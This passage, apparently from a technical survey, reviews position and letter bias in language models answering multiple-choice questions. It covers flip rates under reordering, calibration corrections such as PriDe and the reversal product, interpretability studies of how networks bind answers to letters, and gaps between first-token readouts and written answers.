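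A question that is a near-tie for one model may not be one for another, even when the models are almost identical. Khan and colleagues measured how readily each question's answer flipped, both before and after rounding the model to four bits. The two measurements correlated at only 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.64 in the larger one, so a list of order-sensitive questions from one model may be a poor guide to another.

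Answers that change with the order tend to land on the letters the model's prior favors. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's prior with PriDe on 5% of the questions and compared it with the letters that the changing answers landed on in the rest. They measured the match with a cosine, which is 1 when both deviate from an even split in the same proportions and near zero when they are unrelated. The median on four-option benchmarks was 0.87, compared with −0.10 when they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters.

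Dividing the probabilities by the prior reduced the skew by about 36%, while dividing by the misassigned prior increased it by about 34%, which confirmed the connection between the prior and the skew. The flip rate changed much less, falling by 2% with the correct prior and rising by 7% with the misassigned one.

Post-trained models usually change fewer answers than their base versions when the options are reordered, but the answers that still change sometimes concentrate more on one letter. The pooled spread and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six comparisons where both changed by more than sampling error. Those models would seem more sensitive to order after post-training if judged by the pooled spread alone, even though they changed fewer answers.

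Rotations miss some flips because they cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. For the eight models that Ok and colleagues tested in all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 0.38 over the rotations and 0.47 over all orders. The ranking of the results hardly changed, so rotations are adequate for comparing models but understate how many answers depend on order.

### What the corrections change

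PriDe and batch calibration divide out a shared prior. The *reversal product*, a method from Wei and colleagues, instead runs each question in the given order and in the reverse order, multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product. For example, it chooses an option with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, which scores 0.15, over one with 0.6 and 0.2, which scores 0.12.

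Ok and colleagues compared these methods on the benchmarks with at least three options. In the table, the accuracy range is the gap between the best and worst letters in the answer-moving test. The other columns show changes from the uncorrected answers, in percentage points except for the skew.

| Method | Accuracy range | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy | Stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
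| No correction | 16.7 | | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | −0.8 | −32% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | −1.3 | −39% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | −15.0 | −24% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | −15.7 | −37% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch, then reversal | 4.6 | −16.0 | −46% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy range by similar amounts, but PriDe leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. Under PriDe, 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. PriDe mainly changed which letters the model chose. Among answers to flipping questions, the share that fell on the letter with the highest prior dropped from 34.9% to 22.8%. A model that answered A in all four rotations of a hard question might now answer A twice and C twice, so the content of its answer still changes with the order.

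For 15.4% of model pairs on a benchmark, which model scores higher depends on the rotation. PriDe left this share unchanged, while the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%. A model's accuracy can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate, so fewer flips leave less room for two models to swap ranks.

The reversal product made 15.9% of the questions stop flipping, and about two in five of these settled on a wrong option. Stable wrong answers therefore rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is averaged over the rotations, and a question that goes from three right answers to four adds only a quarter of a question. The share of questions answered correctly in every rotation must have risen by about 8.8 points, since the flip rate fell by 15.0 points and stable wrong answers account for only 6.2 of those.

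About two in five of the newly stable wrong answers did not lower accuracy, because the model had already been wrong in every rotation and had only been switching between wrong options. In nine out of ten cases, the wrong option it settled on was the one it had chosen most often. The reversal product mostly makes a model stick to its most frequent answer, which helps only when that answer is right.

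A low flip rate is not evidence of accuracy, because a program that sorted the options alphabetically and chose the first would never flip. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) introduces Runoff, a more useful method that also never flips. On questions with 20 options, Runoff averaged 73.8% accuracy over two datasets and two models, compared with 73.0% for an ordinary prompt that lists the options. AnyJev, which averages over rotations of the options and still flips, scored 74.5%.

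### Which preferences reversal cancels

The reversal product lowers the skew less than PriDe does because it cancels only some letter preferences. Multiplying an option's two probabilities adds their logarithms, so the option receives the preferences for both letters of a mirrored pair, A with D or B with C. The table shows four preferences, written as amounts added to the letters' logits:

| Preference | A | B | C | D | A + D | B + C |
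|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A alone | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The decline and the alternating preference disappear because the effects in each pair of positions add up to zero. A preference for the outer letters remains in full, since an option at A moves to D and is favored in both places. A preference for A alone remains in part, because options that start at A or D benefit equally and keep an advantage over those that start at B or C.

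Ok and colleagues checked this with the artificial letter preferences they had also used to test PriDe. The declining and alternating preferences changed none of the answers from the reversal product, while the preference for outer letters remained almost in full. In the models' own preferences on four-option benchmarks, about half of the spread remained after reversal on average. But the share that remained correlated at only 0.29 with the change in skew, so it explains little of how that change differs between models.

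Dividing out a prior first removes much of what reversal would leave, which explains why the combined methods have the narrowest accuracy ranges.

### Closed models and repeated prompts

Commercial models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a changed answer may not be caused by the order. To allow for this, Ok and colleagues asked the three OpenAI models the 535 MMLU questions again in the first order. The models replied with a single letter. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as a fast, cheap one.

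| Model | Flip rate | Positional skew | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.342 | 0.011 | 0.168 | 0.210 |

The last two columns can be compared directly because each compares two answers per question. The flip rate is higher because it compares four answers, so random variation has more chances to appear. For Sol and Terra, reordering changed the answer about as often as asking again. Only Luna changed its answer more often after reordering, by 4.2 percentage points, which is more than sampling error would explain. But much of Luna's 34% flip rate is probably unrelated to order.

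None of the three models had a detectable skew toward particular letters, but the evidence against a skew is much stronger for Luna than for Sol. Sol flipped on only about 19 questions, which gives fewer than 80 answers. Letters drawn at random would show a skew of about 0.05 in a sample of that size, so a moderate preference could go unnoticed. Luna flipped on about 183 questions, and its skew was 0.011, below the roughly 0.016 expected by chance.

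Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, found the same limitation with four other commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3. Tamba ran MMLU questions with the answer options in every possible order and detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on MMLU, so Tamba takes the lack of a signal there to mean that bias can't be measured, not that it is absent.

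Larger samples can reveal small preferences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models military escalation scenarios with five possible answers, shuffled for each run. An even split would put 20% of choices in each position. Over about 29,600 answers per model, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, while GPT chose the first 18.2% and the fourth 21.2% of the time. These differences are far too large to be chance in a sample that size, but a test with 535 questions could easily miss them.

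Harder questions also give a model more chances to change its answer. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,700 graduate-level and law examination questions, which had 4 to 32 options, with its options in eight orders and, for comparison, eight times in the original order. In six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reordering raised the share of questions with more than one answer by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repetition alone. Each label moved with its option, so a preference for a label would not have caused these changes.

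Jev gave a very different result. It repeated its answers more consistently than any of the six language models when the order stayed the same, but reordering the options raised its share of changed answers by about 26 percentage points. Repeating a prompt in the same order evidently doesn't show how much the answers depend on that order.

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 170 of the 1,700 questions but gained only six correct answers overall. It went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52. Some of the 170 answers would have changed even if the options had been repeated in the same order. Stable wrong answers were a bigger problem for this model. It gave the same answer in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of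 those answers were wrong, or about 17% of all the questions.

All these results for closed language models are based only on the chosen answers, not their probabilities. A model that gave the right option a probability of 0.99 at A and 0.70 at D would have a flip rate of zero, even though its confidence depended heavily on the order. Whether Sol, Terra or Luna has a letter prior of this kind is unknown.

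*Tampered ML* (2026) found a comparable effect when other strong models had to tell an original machine-learning research design from a tampered version. Even when they picked the original in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and produced longer reasoning when the original came second. The effect was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item, so its stated confidence could not show an effect of order.

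## How the network picks a letter

PriDe and similar corrections work from the model's output probabilities, so they can measure a preference for A but don't show where in the network it arises. Researchers who studied the network's internals mostly began by asking instead how a model that has identified the right option finds its letter.

### Attention heads, projection and patching

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. For each token of the prompt, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the token's *state*, and every layer adds to those numbers. The additions come from two kinds of components. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted average of the information it reads from them to the current token's state. A head *attends*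 to a token if it gives that token a large weight. A *feed-forward layer* processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's state into the logits for the next token.

Attention heads can't use information from later tokens. In a normal prompt, the letter A comes before the content of its option, so the state at that letter can't contain anything about the content. The state at the line break after the option can contain both the letter and the content.

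Because all components add to the same state, the logits are a sum of their contributions:

$$z = \frac{1}{r}\, W_U \sum_{c} f_c .$$

Here $f_c$ is what component $c$ added to the final token's state, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts states into logits, and $r$ is the overall size of the final state. With $r$ held fixed, $W_U f_c / r$ is the amount component $c$ adds to each token's logit. *Vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens, applies the same conversion to a state partway through the network to see which tokens already have the highest logits. The method misses information that isn't yet in a form $W_U$ can convert into logits.

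*Activation patching* tests which internal states the network uses to pick a letter. A researcher runs the model on a question whose right answer is at A, then on a reordered version whose right answer is at B. The researcher then reruns the first version with one internal state replaced by the corresponding state from the second. If the model now answers B, that state carried information that determines the letter.

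### Heads that copy the right letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on six MMLU subjects on which it performs well. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward layers, 32 heads and 13 layers supplied 80% of the direct effect favoring the right letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that other answer.

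The most informative of these components are the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. A letter's state can't contain the content that follows it, so the network must identify the right option elsewhere. Other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, apparently supply this information. They attend from the last token to the content of the right option, and the information they copy influences where the correct letter heads attend. The main content gatherer is in layer 24, and the strongest correct letter head is in layer 40.

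A head sets its weights by comparing a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key* at each earlier token. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance on these questions. Three dimensions are expected, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The result also shows that the heads needed nothing outside those dimensions to tell the four letters apart.

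To find out what the three dimensions represent, the researchers changed the labels. If the dimensions represented "nth item in a list", they should work for any labels. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. With digits, Chinchilla answered badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The mechanism therefore depends partly on the order of the list and partly on the particular letters A to D. The tokens' distance from the start of the prompt matters little, since the patched questions had different lengths.

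Some other components may cause letter bias. "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the 13 feed-forward layers strongly push only one or two letters. But Lieberum and colleagues studied correct answers in subjects the model knew, and did not test whether these components cause wrong answers.

### Knowing the answer but not the format

A model can lack the skill of finding the right letter. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% on MMLU when answering by letter and 32% when answering by the text of the options, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller model also stayed at chance on a task that takes no knowledge, picking the option that matched a given token.

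Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a similar test in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* to separate the two kinds of failure. Its questions contain their own answers, for example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colors. Each question appeared with its right answer at every letter, so a model that always answers A would score 25%. Every model they tested wrote the color correctly when there were no options, so any error on the lettered version comes from the format. Many models were nearly perfect on this test and much worse on MMLU, which suggests that their MMLU errors come from missing knowledge rather than the format.

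The skill appeared suddenly during training. Olmo 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, was near chance on the color test after 80,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000. The gap between the right letter's logit and the others then kept growing. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the right letter was usually ahead, but only narrowly, so a preference for A can overturn many more answers at that stage than a preference of the same size can later.

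Wiegreffe and colleagues then used patching to locate the choice of letter in the post-trained Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers. Replacing the last token's state at layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head at that layer was responsible. The letter appeared in projections only later, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. At layer 29, the feed-forward part raised all four letters about equally, while the attention heads separated the correct one from the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed similar patterns at other layers.

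When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched to the correct label only at layer 29, and Qwen only at layer 23. Patching between prompts labeled A to D and 1 to 4, with the correct option in the same position in both, also pointed to layer 29 in Olmo. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 determines the answer's position in the list and layer 29 determines the matching token.

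In Qwen, projection also showed an early lean toward A at layer 20, which was mostly gone by layer 22. The suspected cause is how common the token is. But all these averages cover only questions the model answered correctly, so they leave out cases where a preference for A changed the answer.

### Choosing an option before its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier tokens as well as the last one. They propose that a model first settles on an option and only later connects it to the letter it has to write, a step they call *binding*. They tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on 2,365 elementary science questions and on a version of the color test that says "this object" instead of naming corn, so that remembered facts can't help.

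The main tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's states. One probe read the state at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. It worked poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. Without further training, it also ranked the colors perfectly at layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen. This makes it less likely that the probe had merely learned quirks of the science questions.

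A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. In the middle layers, it succeeded right after the last option, before the word "Answer". To find out whether the probe was detecting the option's letter or its position in the list, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order. Right after the options, the probe still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, in the late layers, it identified the letter but no longer the position.

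Patching gave a more complicated result. Wong and colleagues measured it by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{changed}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{changed}}},$$

where $z$ is the logit of the original right letter in the patched run, the changed prompt and the original prompt. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original logit. They copied only the part of the state that the first probe reads, from the line break after an option in the original prompt to an option in the changed one. The receiving option had either the same content or the same letter:

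| Change to the prompt | Model | Copied to same content | Copied to same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Contents swapped | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Letters swapped | Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Contents swapped | Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.38 |

They conclude that this part of the state is tied to the letter. But a mark that means "this option is right" would give similar numbers. Suppose the original prompt has white, the right answer, at A and grey at B, and the changed prompt swaps the two colors. Copying white's mark from the original to white in the changed prompt has no effect, because white is already marked as right there. Copying A's mark to A marks grey as right, so the model moves toward A. On this reading, the table is good evidence that the network uses the marks, but not that the marks belong to letters.

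Copying the whole state instead of the mark showed that the state also contains the letter. When only the letters had been swapped, copying white's full state from the original prompt to white in the swapped prompt restored the original letter completely in Llama (1.02) and mostly in Qwen (0.76). White was in the same place in both prompts, so the difference must have come from the letter. The model has therefore already stored some of the link between content and letter when it finishes reading an option.

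The evidence for an early decision is weaker. Patching the signal that the second probe reads had almost no effect right after the options or at the word "Answer". It became effective only near the end of the prompt, most of all at the opening bracket just before the letter. The early signal may be an unused by-product, or it may duplicate information that later layers can also get from the marks on the individual options. Probing can't distinguish these possibilities, because a classifier can learn to read anything that correlates with the answer.

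It is also unclear what the probes predict, because Wong and colleagues describe the target both as the correct option and as the option the model chooses. These differ whenever a bias leads the model to a wrong answer. The study did not test for position bias or other known biases, so it shows a possible mechanism for them but does not establish their cause.

### Where a prior could enter

A preference could arise while the network compares the options. The second probe decodes a position in the list, so a tilt toward the first position at this stage would produce position bias whatever the letters are. A preference could also arise during binding, if the heads that retrieve the right label are biased toward one label. A component near the output could also raise the logit of A regardless of the question, which would be a letter bias.

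*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes a test that could help to separate these cases. It swaps blocks of the prompt and checks whether a head's attention moves with the block or stays at the same position. In a small post-trained Gemma 2 model, heads in early layers mostly followed the position, and heads in late layers mostly followed the symbol. The task was to match entities with their attributes, so the result may not carry over to answer letters. Wong and colleagues studied two models and found that shuffling the labels considerably changed Qwen's internal arrangement of the letters, while Llama's mostly followed the order of the list.

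The place where a prior enters also affects how well it can be divided out. If a component adds a constant $c_\ell$ to the logit of each letter $\ell$, and $s_\ell(x)$ is the rest of the logit, then

$$q(\ell \mid x) \propto \exp(s_\ell(x)) \, \exp(c_\ell).$$

This is a belief multiplied by a fixed prior, which is the form PriDe assumes. A preference inside an attention head behaves differently because the head's weights must sum to one.

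For example, suppose a head gives each letter a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and raises each letter's logit by 5 times its weight. Suppose also that a preference adds 1 to A's score. If the four letters are otherwise tied, A gets a weight of 0.48 and the others 0.17 each, so the preference puts A ahead by 1.5 logits. If C's score is 4 higher than the rest, the same preference narrows C's lead over A by only about 0.3 logits. The prior is about five times as large on the undecided question as on the easy one, so no single prior fits both. This could explain why some answers still change with the order of the options after PriDe is applied.

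### The preference for A in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of a strong preference for answering A in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family. On ARC questions whose right answer was not A, the four sizes of GPT-2 answered A between 55% and 98% of the time. The preference often remained when random characters or words replaced the questions.

They traced much of the preference for A to feed-forward layers late in the network. Such a layer outputs a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary shows which tokens it promotes. In the smallest model, one of the vectors behind the preference promoted "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It". In GPT-2 Medium, the main one promoted "a", "an" and "another". This supports the idea that small models favor A because it is also an English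 word that often begins a sentence. But another vector in GPT-2 Medium promoted "first" and "1", which suggests that order also played some part.

Li and Gao then edited single vectors, which raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy to between 97% and 100% on all five of their datasets. The edit subtracts the direction of the letter A from the vector and, as they define it, adds eight times the direction of the *correct* letter. This supplies the answer, so the figures are not evidence that GPT-2 could answer the questions unaided. The tests also covered only questions that the model had wrongly answered with A. Still, the experiment confirms that a single vector can control which letter the model outputs.

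They also tried swapping the attention weights that a head gave to A and to the right letter. In GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected 92% of the answers in a two-option test about names, but only 24% on ARC and 2% on CommonsenseQA. They conclude that the feed-forward layers matter more than the attention heads.

In Llama 2 7B, the balance seems to be the other way round. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found feed-forward vectors that favored the letter A on ARC and, separately, an attention head that favored the first option. In an ordinary list both push toward the same answer. They *masked* such components, which means switching off their output, and measured accuracy with one solved example per class in the prompt:

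| Masked components | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 41.7% |
| Feed-forward vectors | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Attention heads | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| Both | 53.1% | 44.8% |

The heads account for nearly all of the gain. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues observed on Winogrande, where Llama 2 7B's choices followed an option's line rather than its letter. In Llama 2 13B, masking both kinds of components raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points on either test.

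The accuracy gains are a better test of the method than any reduction in bias, because the method selects for more even answers but not for higher accuracy. *UniBias* picks components that favor certain answers and hardly respond to the input, and it sets the cut-offs by searching for the most even average logits on a small sample.

The feed-forward vectors also help explain the word preferences that corrections with an empty input are meant to measure. When the researchers added up the vectors' effects without any input, "positive" scored higher than "negative" and "good" scored higher than "bad" by a wider margin, but "satisfied" scored lower than "disappointed". Llama 2's answers on film reviews favored the same word in each pair.

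### Pruning the output layer

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, removed parameters from the matrix that converts the final state into logits. They asked each question with its options in many orders and subtracted the average state for right answers from the average state for wrong ones. Averaging the difference over 32 questions gave a "bias vector" $b$. They then scored each row $i$ of the output matrix $W$ by

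$$b_i \sum_j W_{ij},$$

where $j$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and set the highest-scoring rows to zero. A second method leaves the network alone. It adds the option "I don't know" to the prompt and ignores that option when choosing the answer. These are the accuracies on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Original | Pruned | "I don't know" added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
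| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

Pruning helped Llama and Bloomz and reduced selection bias in both, but it hardly changed Mistral. Choi and colleagues argue that the bias is strongest in the final layers because the bias vector is longest there. This is weak evidence, since states can grow as layers add to them. Lieberum and colleagues noted that the last layers of Chinchilla contribute most of the final state's size. A raw difference between two states would then tend to be largest near the end, whatever caused it.

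A more basic problem is that the scoring rule adds up a whole row, so it measures how much that row raises all tokens together, and raising every logit equally doesn't change any probability. A row that raises A and lowers B by the same amount adds nothing to the score, although it would be an obvious source of letter bias. The pruning evidently helps in two of the models, but the rule gives little reason to think the pruned parameters cause the preference.

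The readout used by Choi and colleagues may also contribute to the measured bias. It scores each letter by adding the logits of its two tokens, one with a space and one without. This in effect multiplies the two probabilities, so any bias in a token the model would almost never write affects the score as much as bias in the likely one.

Adding an "I don't know" option raised accuracy more than pruning did, without changing the network. On a corrected version of MMLU, it raised Llama's accuracy from 41.8% to 47.3%, but adding "I know the answer" instead also raised it, to 45.6%. This suggests that the gain does not come only from giving an uncertain model another option to assign probability to. In Mistral, "I know the answer" lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 9.7%. An intervention can reduce a bias even when its cause is unknown, and Choi and colleagues write that the root causes "remain poorly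 understood".

### Training against the prior

A network may contain the information for a right answer and still give a wrong one because of its prior. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied this by having the post-trained Llama 3 8B count letters, decode a simple cipher and form acronyms, all tasks with a definite answer. In one cipher question, the model correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l one by one, then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". It had started with the token "in", which is more likely than the correct "inf", and continued with "field". When counting, it tended to answer with multiples of ten.

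They compared a one-line instruction, "do not rely on your prior knowledge", with *LoRA* fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| LoRA, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| LoRA, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

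None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Fine-tuning could still have taught it the tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider this a smaller factor, because the same training helped much less with multiplication and with writing a given number of letters, where the prior should matter little. The instruction is cleaner evidence for counting and acronyms, because accuracy roughly quadrupled even though the instruction adds no information about the task.

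Their probe results are a reason for caution about the studies of answer letters. The probes were highly accurate when the same answers could appear in both training and test data, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the test answers were new. The probes had learned to produce particular answers instead of reading them from the network. A probe for four answer letters can't be tested on new answers, because all four letters occur in training. Wong and colleagues' shuffled letters and their transfer to the color test partly substitute for that check.

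How far these results apply to letter bias is uncertain. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore the order of the options did not help. A favored letter also differs from a frequent word, because a model can favor a letter for its place on the list. Even for words, the prior was hard to remove with a simple edit. When Zhang and colleagues removed a single direction linked to word frequency, accuracy on acronyms fell from 12.8% to 6.7%.

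Other training methods work on the multiple-choice format directly. Choi and colleagues mention earlier work that strengthened the link between letters and contents, and work that made answers less dependent on order through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Permutation-aware reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for consistent answers across orders, targets the flips that PriDe mostly leaves in place. But a model would also get that reward for always choosing the same wrong option.

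## Whether the first token stands for the model's answer

PriDe, batch calibration and the other corrections for answer letters start from the letters' probabilities at a single point in the text. Those probabilities describe the model's answer only if the model would answer at that point. A post-trained model may instead begin with "Sure", refuse to answer or start to reason.

### When the letters hold little of the probability

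Rescaling hides how much probability the letters have in total. For example, it turns 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 into 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%, although the remaining 0.88 belongs to other tokens. The sum before rescaling, here 0.12, is the *letter mass*. Software that computes letter probabilities already has the numbers needed to report this sum.

Further training can sharply lower the letter mass. Minder and colleagues continued training two of their models on chemistry texts and measured the letter mass on 60 questions. It fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in the model that had seen reflections on values throughout pretraining, and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the one that had not. The most probable next tokens were now the openings of prose sentences. The researchers restored the readout by asking the question in natural language and scoring the letter after "The best course of action is option". Six other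 phrases that commit the model to an answer raised the first model's score from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6%, so the exact wording mattered little.

The letter mass also differs a good deal between open models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models before and after preference training under four training recipes. It counted the questions, out of 500, on which the letters held at least half of the probability both before and after training. The counts for the four recipes were 486, 492, 125 and 308. Leaving out the other questions did not change the main finding, a rise in overconfidence of 0.093.

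In an extreme case, the permitted answers receive almost no probability. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a reading-comprehension question and a short note about the passage. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the prompt quoted the question in full, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost one and gave the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. When it wrote freely, it produced "A" first and "50" on the next line.

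Rescaling the five numbers still gives a complete forecast, but over 240 passages its average AUC for three Qwen3 models was 0.49, so it predicted no better than chance whether a reader would be right. The AUC rose to 0.62 when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped the three models from starting their replies with a letter.

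Tiny probabilities can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence score from the software library lm-polygraph, which is based on prompting a model to say whether its own answer is true. In the three Qwen3 models, the words "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. The library uses the raw probability of "True" as the score, which had an AUC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Measuring the probability of "True" relative to that of "False" raised these to 0.66 and 0.86. Starting the reply with a phrase that leads into the answer gave similar results, 0.63 and 0.87.

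A low letter mass is therefore a reason to test the rescaled probabilities against known answers before using them. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking which token is most probable overall and what the model writes when its output is unrestricted. Either check would have immediately revealed the failed forecast.

### First-token choices and written answers

The most direct test is to let the model write its reply and compare the option it names with the first-token readout. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, did this for six post-trained models, using a classifier to find the option that each reply chose. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

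| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Readouts with similar accuracy can still give different answers. The two readouts gave the first Mistral model almost the same score but disagreed on about one question in seven.

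The disagreement was larger on 414 survey questions about public issues, at 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain much of this, since the 7B model declined to answer more than half of these questions. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but comparing the letters' probabilities still yields a score there because one letter always has the highest probability.

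One of the prompts shows how reading the answer from the first token can create a letter preference. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A prior estimated from the first token would have been accurate for that token, but dividing it out would have corrected for a preference that the written answers mostly lacked.

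Wang and colleagues also found that shuffling the options changed written answers less than first-token answers in five of the six models. The refusals may partly explain this, because a model that declines a question in every order counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its written answer.

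These models are now old, and newer results depend heavily on how the prompt ends. In the forecasting study, the Qwen3 models also answered the reading questions themselves, from their own notes. The option with the highest probability matched the written answer in every case where the software could find one. The test favoured a match, because the prompt asked for exactly one letter and the study left out replies without a recognisable answer, but it shows that a post-trained model can avoid a large mismatch.

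The mismatch can still be large when the answers are names. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compared the probabilities of an outdated answer and a newer one for facts that had changed over time. Adding a date to the prompt made four models rate the newer answer as more probable in 61% to 81% of cases. When the same models wrote freely, they gave the newer answer only 1% to 15% of the time. The comparison shows only which of the two answers is more probable, and the model may write neither of them.

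### Starting the reply for the model

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which the first token can mislead. In *misalignment*, the most probable token isn't an answer letter. In *misinterpretation*, it is a letter but doesn't give the model's answer, as when "A" begins the sentence "A possible answer could be C". The letter mass can detect misalignment but not misinterpretation, because it includes the probability of that "A". Misinterpretation is therefore another reason small models can appear biased toward A.

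Their remedy, *prefilling*, starts the model's reply with text such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reads the next token. Across eight post-trained models, the average gain in accuracy over 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, with accuracy rising from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU and from 31.8% to 98.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions. The model could evidently answer most of the questions, but its letter probabilities at the start of a normal reply hardly reflected this.

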